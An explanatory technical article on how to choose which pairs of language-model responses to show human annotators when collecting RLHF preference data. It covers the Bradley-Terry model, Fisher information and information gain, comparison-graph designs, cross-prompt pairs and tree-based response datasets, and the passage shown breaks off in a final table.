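# Choosing which response pairs to compare when collecting human preference data

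## How a preference label becomes training signal, and when it carries little

Human preference data record people's judgements about which of two responses to a prompt is better. After a large language model has learned to predict text and follow instructions, developers use these data to steer it towards answers that people want. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain why people are asked to compare responses instead of writing ideal ones. Qualities such as tone or politeness rarely have a single correct response, and people find comparing two candidates much easier than writing an ideal answer.

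A preference pair is two responses that an annotator compares side by side. Each judgement takes time, and every project has an annotation budget, set in labels, hours or money. Responses are easy to generate, and ten responses to one prompt make 45 possible pairs, so no realistic budget covers every pair and someone has to choose which ones to label. The choice matters because some labels add almost nothing to what earlier labels have established. Much of the research on this choice uses labels from an AI judge (a model that takes the annotator's place) or labels simulated from a formula, so its results may not carry over to human annotators.

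### From a judgement to a training update

Liu and colleagues illustrate the process with a pair from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on responses from many language models. The prompt asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL's response is simply "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4's response names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking a recent source, since political positions change. The annotator preferred GPT-4's response. For training, this judgement becomes a triple of the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one.

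A developer can use the triple in two ways. The older one is to train a reward model, which gives each response a score. The developer typically takes a pretrained language model, removes its final output layer and adds a component that outputs a single number. The difference between the scores of the two responses is the reward gap, or margin. To connect the gap with what annotators do, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, under which the chance p that an annotator prefers the first response is

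p = 1 / (1 + exp(−gap)).

A gap of 0 gives p = 0.5, and a gap of 2 gives about 0.88. Adding the same amount to both scores leaves p unchanged, so comparisons can reveal only differences between scores.

Training then adjusts the reward model to make the recorded labels more probable. The loss for one label is −log(p), where p is the probability the reward model gave to the response the annotator chose, and the label pushes the score gap with a strength of 1 − p. If an untrained reward model scores the two presidential answers equally, a label favouring the Ramaphosa answer pushes the gap with a strength of 0.5. If the reward model already scores that answer 4 points higher, the strength is only 0.018. Had the annotator chosen the Zuma answer instead, the push would have been 0.982 in the other direction. In a second stage, a reinforcement learning algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimisation,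 updates the language model to produce higher-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting far from its starting point.

The newer method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the language model on the triples without a separate reward model. DPO scores a response by dividing the probability that the model being trained gives it by the probability that a fixed reference model gives it, then taking the logarithm and multiplying by a constant. The loss has the same form as before, so training on a label raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, most strongly when the rejected response currently scores higher.

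The Bradley-Terry model rests on assumptions about annotators that its users seldom state. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set, in which every response has a fixed true score. Each annotator adds a personal bias to each score and always chooses the response with the higher resulting score. Across annotators, the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution. Under these assumptions, p is the share of the annotator population that would choose the first response, although the same formula also follows if the randomness is in each individual judgement.

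Sun and colleagues also point out that preference datasets contain few comparisons per response. In the public arena where visitors vote between language models, 130 models had accumulated more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. A typical preference dataset compares each response only once, so N responses yield N/2 comparisons, well below the order of N log N needed to estimate N separate scores. Reward modelling still works because the scores depend on features that responses share, such as length, accuracy or tone. A label on one pair therefore shifts the scores of many responses that no annotator has seen.

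### How much one label reveals about the gap

Fisher information measures how precisely an observation lets us estimate an unknown quantity. For one label under the Bradley-Terry model, the Fisher information about the gap is p(1 − p). This is the average squared size of the pushes described above when the reward model's p is correct. In that case, the expected answer arrives with probability p and pushes by 1 − p, while the surprising answer arrives with probability 1 − p and pushes by p. The average squared push is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p).

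| Reward gap | Chance that the annotator prefers the higher-scored response | Fisher information of one label | Labels needed to equal one label at gap 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.105 | about 2.4 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.018 | about 14 |

In *Reviving The Classics*, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) compare the bottom row to a chess match between a world champion and a newcomer. The result of such a match gives little information about either player's strength.

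By these figures, a label gives the most information about a pair's own gap when the pair is a near-tie, meaning that the gap is close to zero. But a developer wants to learn the parameters of a reward model that will score other responses, and the information a label gives about those parameters is p(1 − p) multiplied by a matrix built from the difference between the two responses' features. If two responses differ only by a comma, both the gap and the feature difference are near zero, so the label provides almost no information. Shen and colleagues conclude that a good set of comparisons covers a wide range of feature differences while keeping the reward gaps moderate. Their argument is mathematical, and their experiments used existing reward models in place of annotators. People's answers on near-ties may also be less reliable than the formula assumes.

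### Four ways to waste a comparison

A comparison carries little information when its answer is already predictable. Once a reward model scores current facts well above outdated ones, another pair like the one about the South African president will almost certainly come out as expected. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, describe a subtler case. Suppose the evidence so far places the gap between two responses' scores somewhere between 1 and 5. The size of the gap is quite uncertain, but every value in that range favours the same response, so more labels will not change the ranking. If a second pair's gap lies between −0.5 and 0.5, the range is much narrower but either response could be the winner. Zhao and Jun would label the second pair, because their goal is to predict the winner of every pair. Labels on the first pair would still be useful to a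 developer who needs to know how much better one response is, for example because the scores will be used in reinforcement learning.

Annotators are also often split on a pair, in which case more labels confirm the split without resolving it. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined the individual human labels behind two datasets, MultiPref, which has four annotators per pair, and HelpSteer2, which has three to five. By the paper's criteria, annotators diverged on about 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. In samples of these pairs, the paper traced most of the disagreement to taste or vague prompts. For example, two responses to a question about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift were 356 and 53 words long, and people differed over which length they wanted. Errors in the responses contributed to 14% of the sampled disagreements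 in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

The first few labels on a pair that divides annotators are useful because they reveal the disagreement, but standard reward models make poor use of them. Zhang and colleagues found that these models predicted similar score differences whether annotators disagreed or agreed on a pair, even when trained on every annotator's label rather than just the majority vote.

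Some of the variation comes from individuals changing their own answers. In a study of responses that draw on a user's stored history, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that ten people who repeated their judgements after three days preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The sample is small, but 68% is well below what we would expect if each label recorded a stable preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some answers carry no signal, because the annotator had no preference before the question and answered only because the task required it.

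A label can also add little because earlier labels already imply it, which depends more on the rest of the dataset than on the pair itself. In the Bradley-Terry model, score gaps add, so if earlier labels have established that response A leads B by 2 points and B leads C by 2 points, then A leads C by 4, and an annotator who compares A with C will choose A about 98% of the time. How much the existing labels imply depends on which responses they connect, which statisticians describe with a comparison graph. Labels can also be redundant across prompts when the responses share features. After several hundred pairs in which annotators preferred a direct answer to an evasive one, another such pair will probably add little, even if the prompt is new.

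Finally, the label may compare responses that the trained model will never produce. Developers often collect labels on the outputs of an early version of a model and then train it until it writes quite differently. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that a reward model fitted to the early outputs gives inconsistent estimates for the later ones. For example, an accurate ranking of two clumsy summaries may help little in ranking two fluent ones. DPO has a similar problem when high-quality responses are missing from the pairs. According to a theorem in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025), training gives the model no signal to move towards those responses, however clear the preferences in the pairs are.

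One remedy is to keep collecting labels on the current model's outputs. In an early trial with human annotators, described in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the developers gathered new comparisons throughout training and refitted the reward model 19 times after the first fit. Fresh labels were important for summarisation but not for simpler style tasks. The theory in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) also supports collecting new labels. In that theory, a fixed set of responses limits what a model can learn, whereas a first batch of labels can move the model towards responses that make the next batch more useful. Old labels remain partly useful when the features that drove the judgement also appear in the new outputs.

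### Information gain

Fisher information describes how precise a measurement one label provides, but not how much remains to be learned. Information gain accounts for both. It is how much one more label is expected to reduce uncertainty about the scores, measured in bits. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) showed how to calculate it without the usually intractable step of measuring uncertainty over all of a model's parameters.

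Their method starts from a range of reward models that are all compatible with the labels so far, weighted by how plausible each one is. For a given pair, each of these models predicts a probability p that the first response will win. The information gain is then

entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the predictions.

Entropy here measures how uncertain a yes-or-no outcome is. It is 1 bit for a 50/50 outcome, about 0.47 bits for a 90/10 outcome and 0 for a certainty. The first term is high when the combined prediction is uncertain. The second is high when each plausible model's own prediction is also uncertain, which means that the uncertainty comes from annotators and more labels won't remove it. *BatchBALD* (2019) gives the same interpretation, in which a pair scores well when the combined prediction is uncertain but the individual models are confident. The models' predictions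 must then conflict, and a label can show which models are wrong.

Suppose the average prediction is 50/50 for two pairs. For the necklace pair, many earlier labels have established that p is 0.5. The average prediction has an entropy of 1 bit. Every plausible model also predicts 0.5, with an entropy of 1 bit, so the gain is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. The next annotator's choice is unpredictable, but it gives no information about which model is right.

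The other pair might be two answers to a medical question, one cautious and one specific, on a topic that no earlier label covers. Here p is 0.9 under half of the plausible reward models and 0.1 under the other half. The average is again 0.5, with an entropy of 1 bit, but each model's prediction has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, so the gain is about 0.53 bits. If the annotator picks the first response, the probability that p is 0.9 rises from 50% to 90%. A second annotator who agrees raises it to almost 99%.

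A selection rule determines which pair an annotator sees next. A rule based only on outcome uncertainty would rank these two pairs equally. Shen and colleagues describe a widely used rule of this type, entropy sampling, which picks the pairs whose predicted p is closest to 0.5. In 2011, Houlsby and colleagues warned about such rules, citing demonstrations on small artificial problems in which one kept selecting the cases with the noisiest observations. Applied to preference data, such a rule could spend a good part of the annotation budget on questions of taste.

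Research on image classification supports the distinction. In *Beyond the Loss Curve*, Khorasani, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a generative model to build an artificial classification task, so that they could calculate exactly how much of a classifier's uncertainty more data could remove. Selecting images by the removable part used labels more efficiently than standard rules that mix the two parts. This calculation isn't possible for human preferences because the true probabilities are unknown. For classification in general, *JUCAL* (2026) recommends collecting more labels if the removable part dominates, and otherwise measuring more about each case. When annotators split on a preference pair, the equivalent of measuring more would be to record who each annotator is, or to ask what the prompt's author wanted.

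The two pairs also show why Fisher information can be misleading when used alone. It is 0.25 for the necklace pair, the highest possible value, and only 0.09 for the medical pair, whichever half of the models is right. Yet a label on the necklace pair would add little because the gap it measures is already known. For a gap with a small remaining variance v, the information gain in bits is roughly 0.72 × p(1 − p) × v, so it falls to zero as v does. Fisher-based rules can make the same correction by adding the information from past labels, and Shen and colleagues test a variant that does so.

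Information gain is still used. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), for example, uses it to choose which pairs of trajectories, or recorded sequences of behaviour, to show an annotator. Three difficulties limit it in practice.

The first is obtaining the range of plausible models, since a single reward model outputs one p for each pair and cannot separate the necklace case from the medical one. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo, Tigas and colleagues, 2024) approximates the range by training several small networks on top of one frozen language model and comparing their predictions. If the networks share a mistake, their predictions will agree where there should be doubt.

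Another difficulty is that Houlsby and colleagues' rule assumes the reward model learns from each label before the next choice, but labelling programmes send out hundreds of pairs at once. If each pair were scored separately, a hundred near-copies of the medical pair would all score highly, even though the first few labels would be enough to predict the rest. Melo and colleagues, who worked with existing human labels on summaries, observed this redundancy and added a term that spreads the chosen prompts more widely.

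Information gain also doesn't account for how the reward model will be used. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) points out that a label can reduce uncertainty about a model's parameters without improving the predictions that matter, and that avoiding this requires specifying which inputs the model will have to judge. For preference data, those inputs are the responses of the language model being trained, which change as training proceeds.

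### Competing answers to "which pair next?"

Researchers have proposed several ways to spend the next label:

- Plan the whole pattern of comparisons in advance, so that the labels connect all the responses with as little redundancy as possible.
- Compare responses that share a beginning and then diverge, so that the judgement bears on the part where they differ.
- Schedule comparisons as results come in, as a sorting procedure or a tournament does, and let each result determine the next match.
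- Ask where the reward model is most uncertain, whether by information gain or by a simpler measure such as the width of the confidence interval on p, which one of the rules in *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) maximises.
- Choose clear-gap pairs, in which one response is so much better that most annotators would agree.
- Pick at random, which costs nothing to compute and does not depend on a reward model that may be wrong.

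## Fixing the comparisons in advance: paths, stars, trees and denser graphs

A labelling programme can choose all its pairs before labelling starts. This requires no reward model, so a bad early model cannot lead to poor choices of pairs, and any number of annotators can work in parallel. The case for choosing pairs in advance is strongest when the responses are close in quality. Every label then provides a Fisher information of about 0.25 about the difference in score between the two responses compared, whichever pair it covers, so the accuracy of the scores depends on how the pairs connect the responses.

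Sports leagues face the same problem when they schedule games. *Optimal Data Collection For Informative Rankings Expose Well-Connected Graphs* (Osting, 2012) examined American college football, where teams are grouped into conferences. It found schedules with the same number of games that would have produced a much more informative ranking, and argued for more games between conferences. In a dataset of film ratings, a small number of well-chosen extra comparisons also made the ranking significantly more informative.

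### How the graph limits accuracy

A comparison graph has a node for each response and an edge for each pair that annotators compare. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) shows how the shape of this graph affects the error in the estimated scores. The results cover the Bradley-Terry model and the similar Thurstone model, which uses a normal distribution instead of a logistic one.

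They describe the graph with a matrix called the graph Laplacian, which has one row and one column for each response. The diagonal entry for a response is the share of all labels that involve it. The entry for two different responses is minus the share of labels that compare those two. If the estimated scores are wrong by amounts e₁, e₂ and so on, multiplying the Laplacian by these errors on both sides gives

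eᵀLe = sum over pairs of (share of labels on the pair) × (eᵢ − eⱼ)².

This is the average squared error in the score gaps between the responses that annotators compared. When it is close to zero for some pattern of errors, the labels contain almost no evidence against that pattern, even if the individual scores are far off.

The smallest eigenvalue of the Laplacian is always 0, because adding the same amount to every score changes no gap. The second-smallest, λ₂, is the value of the sum for the hardest pattern to detect among those that average zero and whose squares add up to 1. If the graph falls into two pieces, λ₂ is also 0, because all the scores in one piece could rise together without changing any gap that an annotator judged. On a path, where each response is compared only with its neighbours in line, the hardest pattern to detect is a slow drift, with scores that go gradually from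 too low at one end to too high at the other. The gap between the two ends is then badly wrong, even though each gap between neighbours is nearly right.

For d responses and n labels, Shah and colleagues proved that the total squared error is at most of order d/(λ₂n). The largest possible λ₂ is 2/(d − 1), so the best guarantee from this bound is of order d²/n. They also proved that no graph or estimation method can improve on that order in the worst case. The d²/n scale arises because, if n labels are spread evenly over d responses, each response takes part in about n/d of them and has an error variance of order d/n, which is then summed over d responses.

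The complete graph, which compares every pair, reaches d²/n. So do the star, which compares one reference response with each of the others, and the expander, in which each response is compared with only a few others but no large group of responses is nearly cut off from the rest. For a path, λ₂ shrinks like 1/d³, and the worst-case error lies between order d³/n and order d⁴/n. The same range applies to the barbell, which is two fully compared groups joined by a single pair. If the number of responses doubles, keeping the total squared error constant therefore takes about four times as many labels with a star and at least eight times as many with a path.

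Covering a complete graph means comparing every pair, which takes 499,500 labels for 1,000 responses even if each pair is compared only once. The number of labels an expander needs grows only in proportion to the number of responses, and Shah and colleagues recommend expanders over the complete graph when the sample is small.

### Fifteen responses and 140 labels

Orders of magnitude leave out the constants, so a worked example of realistic size is useful. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (Han, Luo and Xu, 2026) treats the graph as an electrical network. Each edge is a wire whose conductance is the number of labels on it multiplied by p(1 − p). In a well-connected graph with enough labels, the variance of an estimated gap is approximately the effective resistance between the two responses, which is the resistance of a single wire that could replace the network between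 them.

A tree of comparisons is a connected graph without loops, so it joins 15 responses with 14 edges. If 140 labels are split evenly among those edges, each edge gets ten. When the responses have nearly equal scores, each edge has a conductance of 10 × 0.25 = 2.5, and the estimated gap across it has a variance of 1/2.5 = 0.4. *Optimal designs for discrete choice models via graph Laplacians* (2022) uses the fact that a tree has only one route between any two responses. The estimated gap between them is the sum of the gaps along that route, and each of those gaps is estimated from separate labels, so their variances add.

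On a path, the estimated gap between two responses has a variance of 0.4 for neighbours, 0.8 for responses two steps apart, and 5.6 for the two ends, which are 14 steps apart. The standard error for the ends is therefore about 2.4 points, larger than the gap at which 88% of annotators agree. Pairs on the path are 5.3 steps apart on average, compared with 3.5 in a balanced binary tree and 1.9 in a star. The table also includes four graphs with loops, each with the same total of 140 labels spread evenly over its edges.

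| Comparison graph | Pairs compared | Average variance of a gap | Variance for the worst pair | Independent loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path | 14 | 2.13 | 5.6 | 0 |
| Balanced binary tree | 14 | 1.40 | 2.4 | 0 |
| Barbell (groups of 7 and 8) | 50 | 1.29 | 2.2 | 36 |
| Ring (a path with its ends joined) | 15 | 1.14 | 1.6 | 1 |
| Star | 14 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Each response against four others | 30 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 16 |
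| All pairs | 105 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 91 |

In the bottom row, each pair receives only 1.33 labels on average, which alone would leave a variance of 3. The variance falls to 0.4 because any two responses are also linked through each of the other 13, and these indirect routes together supply 87% of the precision. For near-equal scores, no allocation of 140 labels can reach a lower average variance.

The star's average is less than twice the minimum, however many responses there are. The path's average is (d + 1)/3 times the minimum for d responses, which is 5.3 times for 15 responses and about 34 times for 100. Comparing many different pairs is not enough by itself, because the barbell covers 50 pairs and still does worse than the star. Every comparison between the barbell's two groups depends on the 2.8 labels on the bridge. A programme could build a barbell by accident if it mainly compared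 outputs from the same model version.

The row with four opponents per response is a small version of an expander. The responses form a ring, and each is compared with those one and four places away on either side. This uses 30 of the 105 possible pairs, and the average variance is within a fifth of the minimum. Han and colleagues give a rule of thumb that, in a well-connected graph with at most one label per pair, the resistance between two responses is roughly 1/a + 1/b, where a and b are the numbers of comparisons each takes part in. Once the graph is well connected, giving each response enough opponents matters much more than which opponents it gets.

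Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama (2019) proved in *Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* that when every compared pair has many labels, the relative error in the estimated qualities scales with the square root of the graph's resistance. Their upper and lower bounds match up to logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on how unequal the items' qualities are. For near-equal responses on a path, this narrows Shah and colleagues' range for the total squared error to its lower end, order d³/n.

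### Tests with simulated labels and with people

Shah and colleagues tested their theory with labels simulated from the Thurstone model, averaging 40 trials for each result. They generated the true scores in six ways, four of them each designed to be especially hard for one graph. The error was lowest for the complete graph and the star, and highest for the path and the barbell. For the complete graph and the star, the error followed d²/n even on the scores designed to be hardest for them.

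They also ran three experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Workers compared the areas of circles, the ages of people in photographs or the distances between cities. For each experiment, they recruited 140 workers at 20 cents a task and randomly assigned each worker to one of five graphs: a path, a barbell, a two-dimensional grid, an expander or the complete graph. They computed scores from the answers of five randomly chosen workers at a time. Scores from the complete graph were closest to the true values and scores from the path were furthest from them, broadly as the theory predicts.

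People gave these labels, but the questions had correct answers, unlike many questions about language model responses. In separate tasks in the same paper, 6% to 17% of workers' comparisons of circles, ages and distances were wrong. When workers compared advertising tag-lines for a product, which is closer to judging prose, 44% of the answers disagreed with one another. Shah and colleagues did not test different graphs on the tag-lines, and they caution that results may differ from the theory when people do not behave as the model assumes.

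### Circular preferences and distant references

Annotators' preferences can depart from the model by being circular, with most annotators preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. This can happen even when every individual is consistent. Suppose a third of annotators rank three answers, from best to worst, as brief, detailed, chatty. Another third rank them detailed, chatty, brief, and the rest rank them chatty, brief, detailed. Then two-thirds prefer brief to detailed, two-thirds prefer detailed to chatty, and two-thirds prefer chatty to brief.

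No set of Bradley-Terry scores can reproduce this circle. Scores fitted to a path that compares only brief with detailed and detailed with chatty would still appear to fit perfectly, with a gap of 0.69 for each pair. But they would predict that 80% of annotators prefer brief to chatty, when the true figure is 33%. Labelling the third pair as well would give three equal scores and a prediction of 50% for every pair, so the mismatch with the recorded 67% would be visible.

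Every tree has this blind spot. A tree has exactly as many edges as there are gaps to estimate, so the scores can match the result on every edge, leaving no results to check them against. Each independent loop in a graph provides one check, because the gaps around it should add up to zero. The ring therefore has one check and the graph with four opponents per response has 16, while the path and the star have none, despite the star's low variance.

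The instructions given to annotators can also hide circles. In *Cheems* (2025), a guide to building reward models for Chinese, annotators first score the responses, then compare those with equal scores pair by pair. They merge their judgements into a complete ranking and resolve any contradictions. This catches careless mistakes, but the final ranking cannot contain a circle even if the annotator's preferences did.

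Another weakness of the star is that every estimate depends on comparisons with the reference response. Its average variance of 0.75 holds only if the reference is about as good as the other responses. If the other 14 responses are similar to each other but the reference is 2 points better, the variance of the estimated gap between any two of those 14 rises from 0.8 to 1.9. If the reference is 4 points better, the variance is 11.3, far higher than the path's variance when scores are nearly equal. This could easily happen in a programme that uses a polished human answer as the reference for a weak model's outputs.

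Lopsided results can also prevent the standard method from producing usable scores. Han and colleagues explain that the scores that best fit the labels are finite only if a chain of wins leads from every response to every other. In a tree, this requires at least one vote in each direction on every edge. When the gap is 2 points, ten labels will all favour the better response about 28% of the time. In a star whose reference leads all 14 others by 2 points, at least one edge will be unanimous about 99% of the time. Developers can keep the scores finite by penalising extreme values, but then the size of the largest gaps depends partly on the penalty.

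A second reference helps with several of these problems. Comparing two references with each of the other 13 responses takes 26 pairs and gives 12 independent loops. With near-equal scores and 140 labels, the average variance is 0.65, slightly lower than the star's. If the two references differ in quality, a response far from one may be close to the other.

When responses differ widely in quality, a path can be the best design. Kahle, Röttger and Schwabe (2019), in *The semi-algebraic geometry of optimal designs for the Bradley-Terry model*, studied D-optimal designs, which make the joint confidence region for all the scores as small as possible. They proved that when a D-optimal design uses the minimum number of pairs, its graph is always a path. The path follows the order of quality, so annotators compare each response with the ones just above and below it. When quality rises steeply along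 the path, the result of comparing two distant responses directly is so predictable that it is more informative to add up the estimated differences between neighbours. With equally spaced scores, their condition for a path to be optimal holds once neighbours are about 1.1 points apart, which means 75% of annotators prefer the better one, but it fails when scores are nearly equal.

This result supports the path less than it might seem, because D-optimality does not minimise the average variance of the estimated gaps. When scores are nearly equal, a path and a star tie on D-optimality, although the path's average variance is almost three times as large. Laying out the path also requires knowing the order of quality beforehand. Kahle and colleagues suggest a small screening experiment to estimate the scores roughly, and adaptive schedules go further and use each result to help choose the next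 pair.

### Most preference datasets are in pieces

The theory so far assumes that all the responses belong to one connected graph, but few datasets for training reward models look like that. In the usual format, which *Users as Annotators* (2025) describes, each prompt has just one pair of responses. Ten thousand such prompts produce 20,000 responses in 10,000 separate pieces, each with a single edge, so λ₂ is 0. There is no choice of which pair to compare within a prompt, because two responses form only one pair. Rearranging the labels would not join all the pieces either, because connecting 20,000 responses takes at least 19,999 labels, about twice as many as the dataset has.

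Only the features that responses share across prompts connect these pieces, so variety within the pairs matters more than a well-connected graph of individual responses. If the score is a weighted sum of features, the matrix of feature differences takes the place of the Laplacian, and a feature that never differs within a pair is the counterpart of a disconnected piece. For example, if the two responses to each prompt either both cite their sources or both don't, no number of labels will show how much annotators value citations, and the model's weight for that feature will be a guess.

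The graph theory still applies when a programme collects several responses to one prompt, but the choice of graph matters less. With four responses, the path's average variance is 1.67 times that of comparing all six pairs, and the star's is 1.5 times. An annotator who ranks all four at once covers every pair in one task. In tree-based datasets, responses branch from shared beginnings, so their text connects them instead of extra comparisons.

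### Comparing responses to different prompts

Mathematically, a reward model doesn't require both responses in a pair to answer the same prompt. Sun and colleagues propose also comparing responses to different prompts. An annotator might see a tax question and its answer next to a request for a poem and the resulting poem, and choose whichever response serves its own prompt better.

Their main argument is that annotators would label such pairs correctly more often. Responses that one model gives to one prompt tend to be similar in quality, and people find close calls difficult. Responses to different prompts differ for an additional reason, since the model handles some prompts better than others, so the gaps are larger on average. Sun and colleagues prove that accuracy is at least as high across prompts under two main assumptions:

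- For each prompt, the scores of the responses are spread symmetrically around a single peak, and this distribution has the same shape for every prompt apart from its centre and width.
- Annotators pick the truly better response more often as the gap grows, with each additional point of gap helping less than the one before, and their accuracy depends on nothing else.

Their formulas show how large the effect could be. If the scores for each prompt follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model, annotators label 67.5% of same-prompt pairs correctly. If the prompts' average scores also vary with a standard deviation of 1, annotators label 72.5% of cross-prompt pairs correctly.

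The experiments used two datasets of prompts, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness, and responses from six versions of the Gemma and Llama 3 models. Existing reward models labelled the pairs, with random errors that were more frequent when the two responses' scores were closer. Sun and colleagues trained new reward models on 40,000 of these labels and used them to pick the best of many responses to each test prompt. They then scored the chosen responses with the original reward models. Responses chosen by the models trained on cross-prompt pairs scored higher than those chosen by the models trained on same-prompt pairs.

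The size of the benefit depended on the choice of same-prompt pairs. When Sun and colleagues paired the two middle-ranked responses out of ten, same-prompt training often failed to produce a useful reward model, and cross-prompt pairs helped a great deal. Cross-prompt comparison made little difference when they paired the best response with the worst. Randomly chosen same-prompt pairs had average gaps close to those of the middle-ranked pairs, which suggests that ordinary datasets could benefit from cross-prompt comparison. In a follow-up, Shen and colleagues found that cross-prompt labels improved learning efficiency in most cases for every selection rule they tried, and the boost was noticeable for entropy sampling.

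It is less clear why the labels helped. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a larger gap between two responses' scores makes a label more likely to be correct but less informative about the size of the gap. Cross-prompt pairs also differ in more features, which could explain part of the improvement. But some of that extra information is about which prompts attract high scores, which doesn't help a developer who only needs to rank responses to the same prompt.

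The simulated labels come from a reward model that scores every response on one scale, so comparing a tax answer with a poem always gives a definite result, and the difficulty depends only on the gap between the two scores. Human annotators would have to read two prompts, judge each response against its own purpose and then decide which succeeds better. They might be slower and less consistent, or might favour the kind of task they care about more. Neither paper asked people to make these comparisons, so the improvement in human labels that the argument depends on is still untested.

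## Comparing responses that share a beginning: tree-based against chain-based datasets

Preference datasets that draw their pairs at random from a pool of responses can still differ in how the language model wrote those responses. For a chain-based dataset, the model writes each response from scratch. For a tree-based dataset, it writes a beginning, continues it in more than one way and then branches again, so many responses have the same opening text. *Reward Generalization in RLHF* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024; final version 2025) draws this distinction and proposes tree-based datasets as a way to train a better reward model from the same number of labels.

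The names "tree-based" and "chain-based" describe only how the model wrote the responses, not the paths and trees of comparisons in the previous section. The comparison graph is random in both designs.

### Growing a tree of responses

The procedure starts with the prompt as the root of the tree. It finds a node with room for another branch and has the model generate a complete response from all the text from the root to that node. It then cuts the new text into segments, one for each remaining level, and attaches them below the node. This repeats until the tree is full.

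Take a tree with two levels and two branches at each node, grown from a prompt that asks for help making a strawberry smoothie:

1. The model writes a full recipe, which the procedure cuts into a list of ingredients and a method.
2. The list of ingredients has room for a second branch, so the model receives the prompt and that list and writes another method.
3. The root also has room, so the model writes a new recipe from scratch, with its own ingredients and method.
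4. The model writes a second method for the new ingredients.

The tree now contains four recipes, which form six pairs. Two of these pairs have the same ingredients and differ only in the method. The other four share only the prompt.

Qiu and colleagues used two branches per node and at most three levels in their experiments, which gives up to eight responses per prompt. A full tree has 28 possible pairs. Four share two segments, eight share one and 16 share none, so a randomly chosen pair has no shared beginning 57% of the time. In the data they collected, the shared text made up only about 14% of the average response.

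Qiu and colleagues print one pair of each type for the smoothie prompt. The chain-based recipes measure the strawberries differently and describe different methods, while the tree-based recipes have identical ingredients and differ only in method. GPT-4, which labelled the data, preferred the shorter recipe in both pairs. The reasoning printed for the two judgements is identical, so the example illustrates the format but gives no evidence that GPT-4 judges the two types differently.

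### How labels inform responses that nobody compared

Qiu and colleagues also offer a theory of why the text structure might matter. For a single prompt, it uses a graph called an induced Bayesian network, with a node for every response the model could give, including those outside the dataset. Some edges are labels, each joining two responses that an annotator has compared. Others join responses that a pretrained model already treats as related, such as two wordings of the same recipe. Learning the score of one then gives information about the other, even without a label.

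An inference path is any route through this graph from one response to another. As in a tree of comparisons, the variances of the edges along the path add up. The inference distance between two responses is the lowest variance of any path between them. Its average over all pairs of possible responses measures how uncertain a reward model trained on the dataset would remain. The electrical-network calculation in the previous section combined every path between two responses. Qiu and colleagues mostly count only the path with the lowest variance, but they average the labels when many labels connect the same two groups of responses.

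The theory also needs a description of the task. Suppose we divide all possible responses into M clusters of roughly equal size. The structural function F(M) is the smallest value d for which some division satisfies

average distance within each cluster, without using any labels ≤ d.

F(1), which Qiu and colleagues write as I, is the average distance before any division. If related responses form a long line, cutting it into M pieces makes each piece 1/M as long, so F(M) falls in proportion to 1/M. If every response is closely related to one central response, dividing the set into clusters barely changes F(M). Qiu and colleagues interpret a fast fall in F(M) as a sign that the task has diverse contexts.

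In a chain-based dataset with D labels, a route between two responses alternates between crossing a label into another cluster and travelling within that cluster to the next labelled response. If one unit is the variance of a single label, the mean inference distance is at most of the order of

[log M / log(D/M)] × (1 + F(M)),

for the best choice of M. The fraction in square brackets is roughly the number of labels on the route. With 20,000 labels, it is about 1.2 for 200 clusters and 2.3 for 1,000. Smaller clusters therefore shorten each trip within a cluster but require more trips.

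The theory's tree has B main branches with B responses on each. Responses on the same branch are very similar, so a route that reaches a branch finds the next labelled response close by. The corresponding bound is

F(B/log B) + [log B / log(D/B)] × (1 + F(B^(1+γ))).

The first term covers the trips at the two ends, from an arbitrary response to the nearest branch. The last term, with γ a positive constant, covers the trips within a branch, which are much shorter. A route through a tree-based dataset therefore has long trips only at its ends, while a route through a chain-based dataset has one after almost every label. However, the end trips are somewhat longer in a tree-based dataset, because there are gaps between the branches.

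### When the tree has the better bound

Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on the task and the amount of data. Qiu and colleagues find a difference between the two designs only when F(M) falls like I × M^(−a), with a decay exponent a between 0 and 1, which they associate with diverse contexts. For the slower falls they consider, the bounds for the two designs are of the same order.

When contexts are diverse and labels are scarce, much uncertainty remains within each cluster. The tree-based bound is then smaller by a factor of

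(log D)^(1−a) / log log D.

With plentiful data, the variance within clusters becomes negligible and label noise matters more. The chain-based bound is then smaller by a factor of (log D)^(2a/(2+a)). The table gives both factors for 20,000 labels, using natural logarithms and omitting the constants that the theory does not specify.

| Decay exponent a | Chain-based bound divided by tree-based bound, scarce data | Tree-based bound divided by chain-based bound, plentiful data |
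|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.55 | 4.2 |

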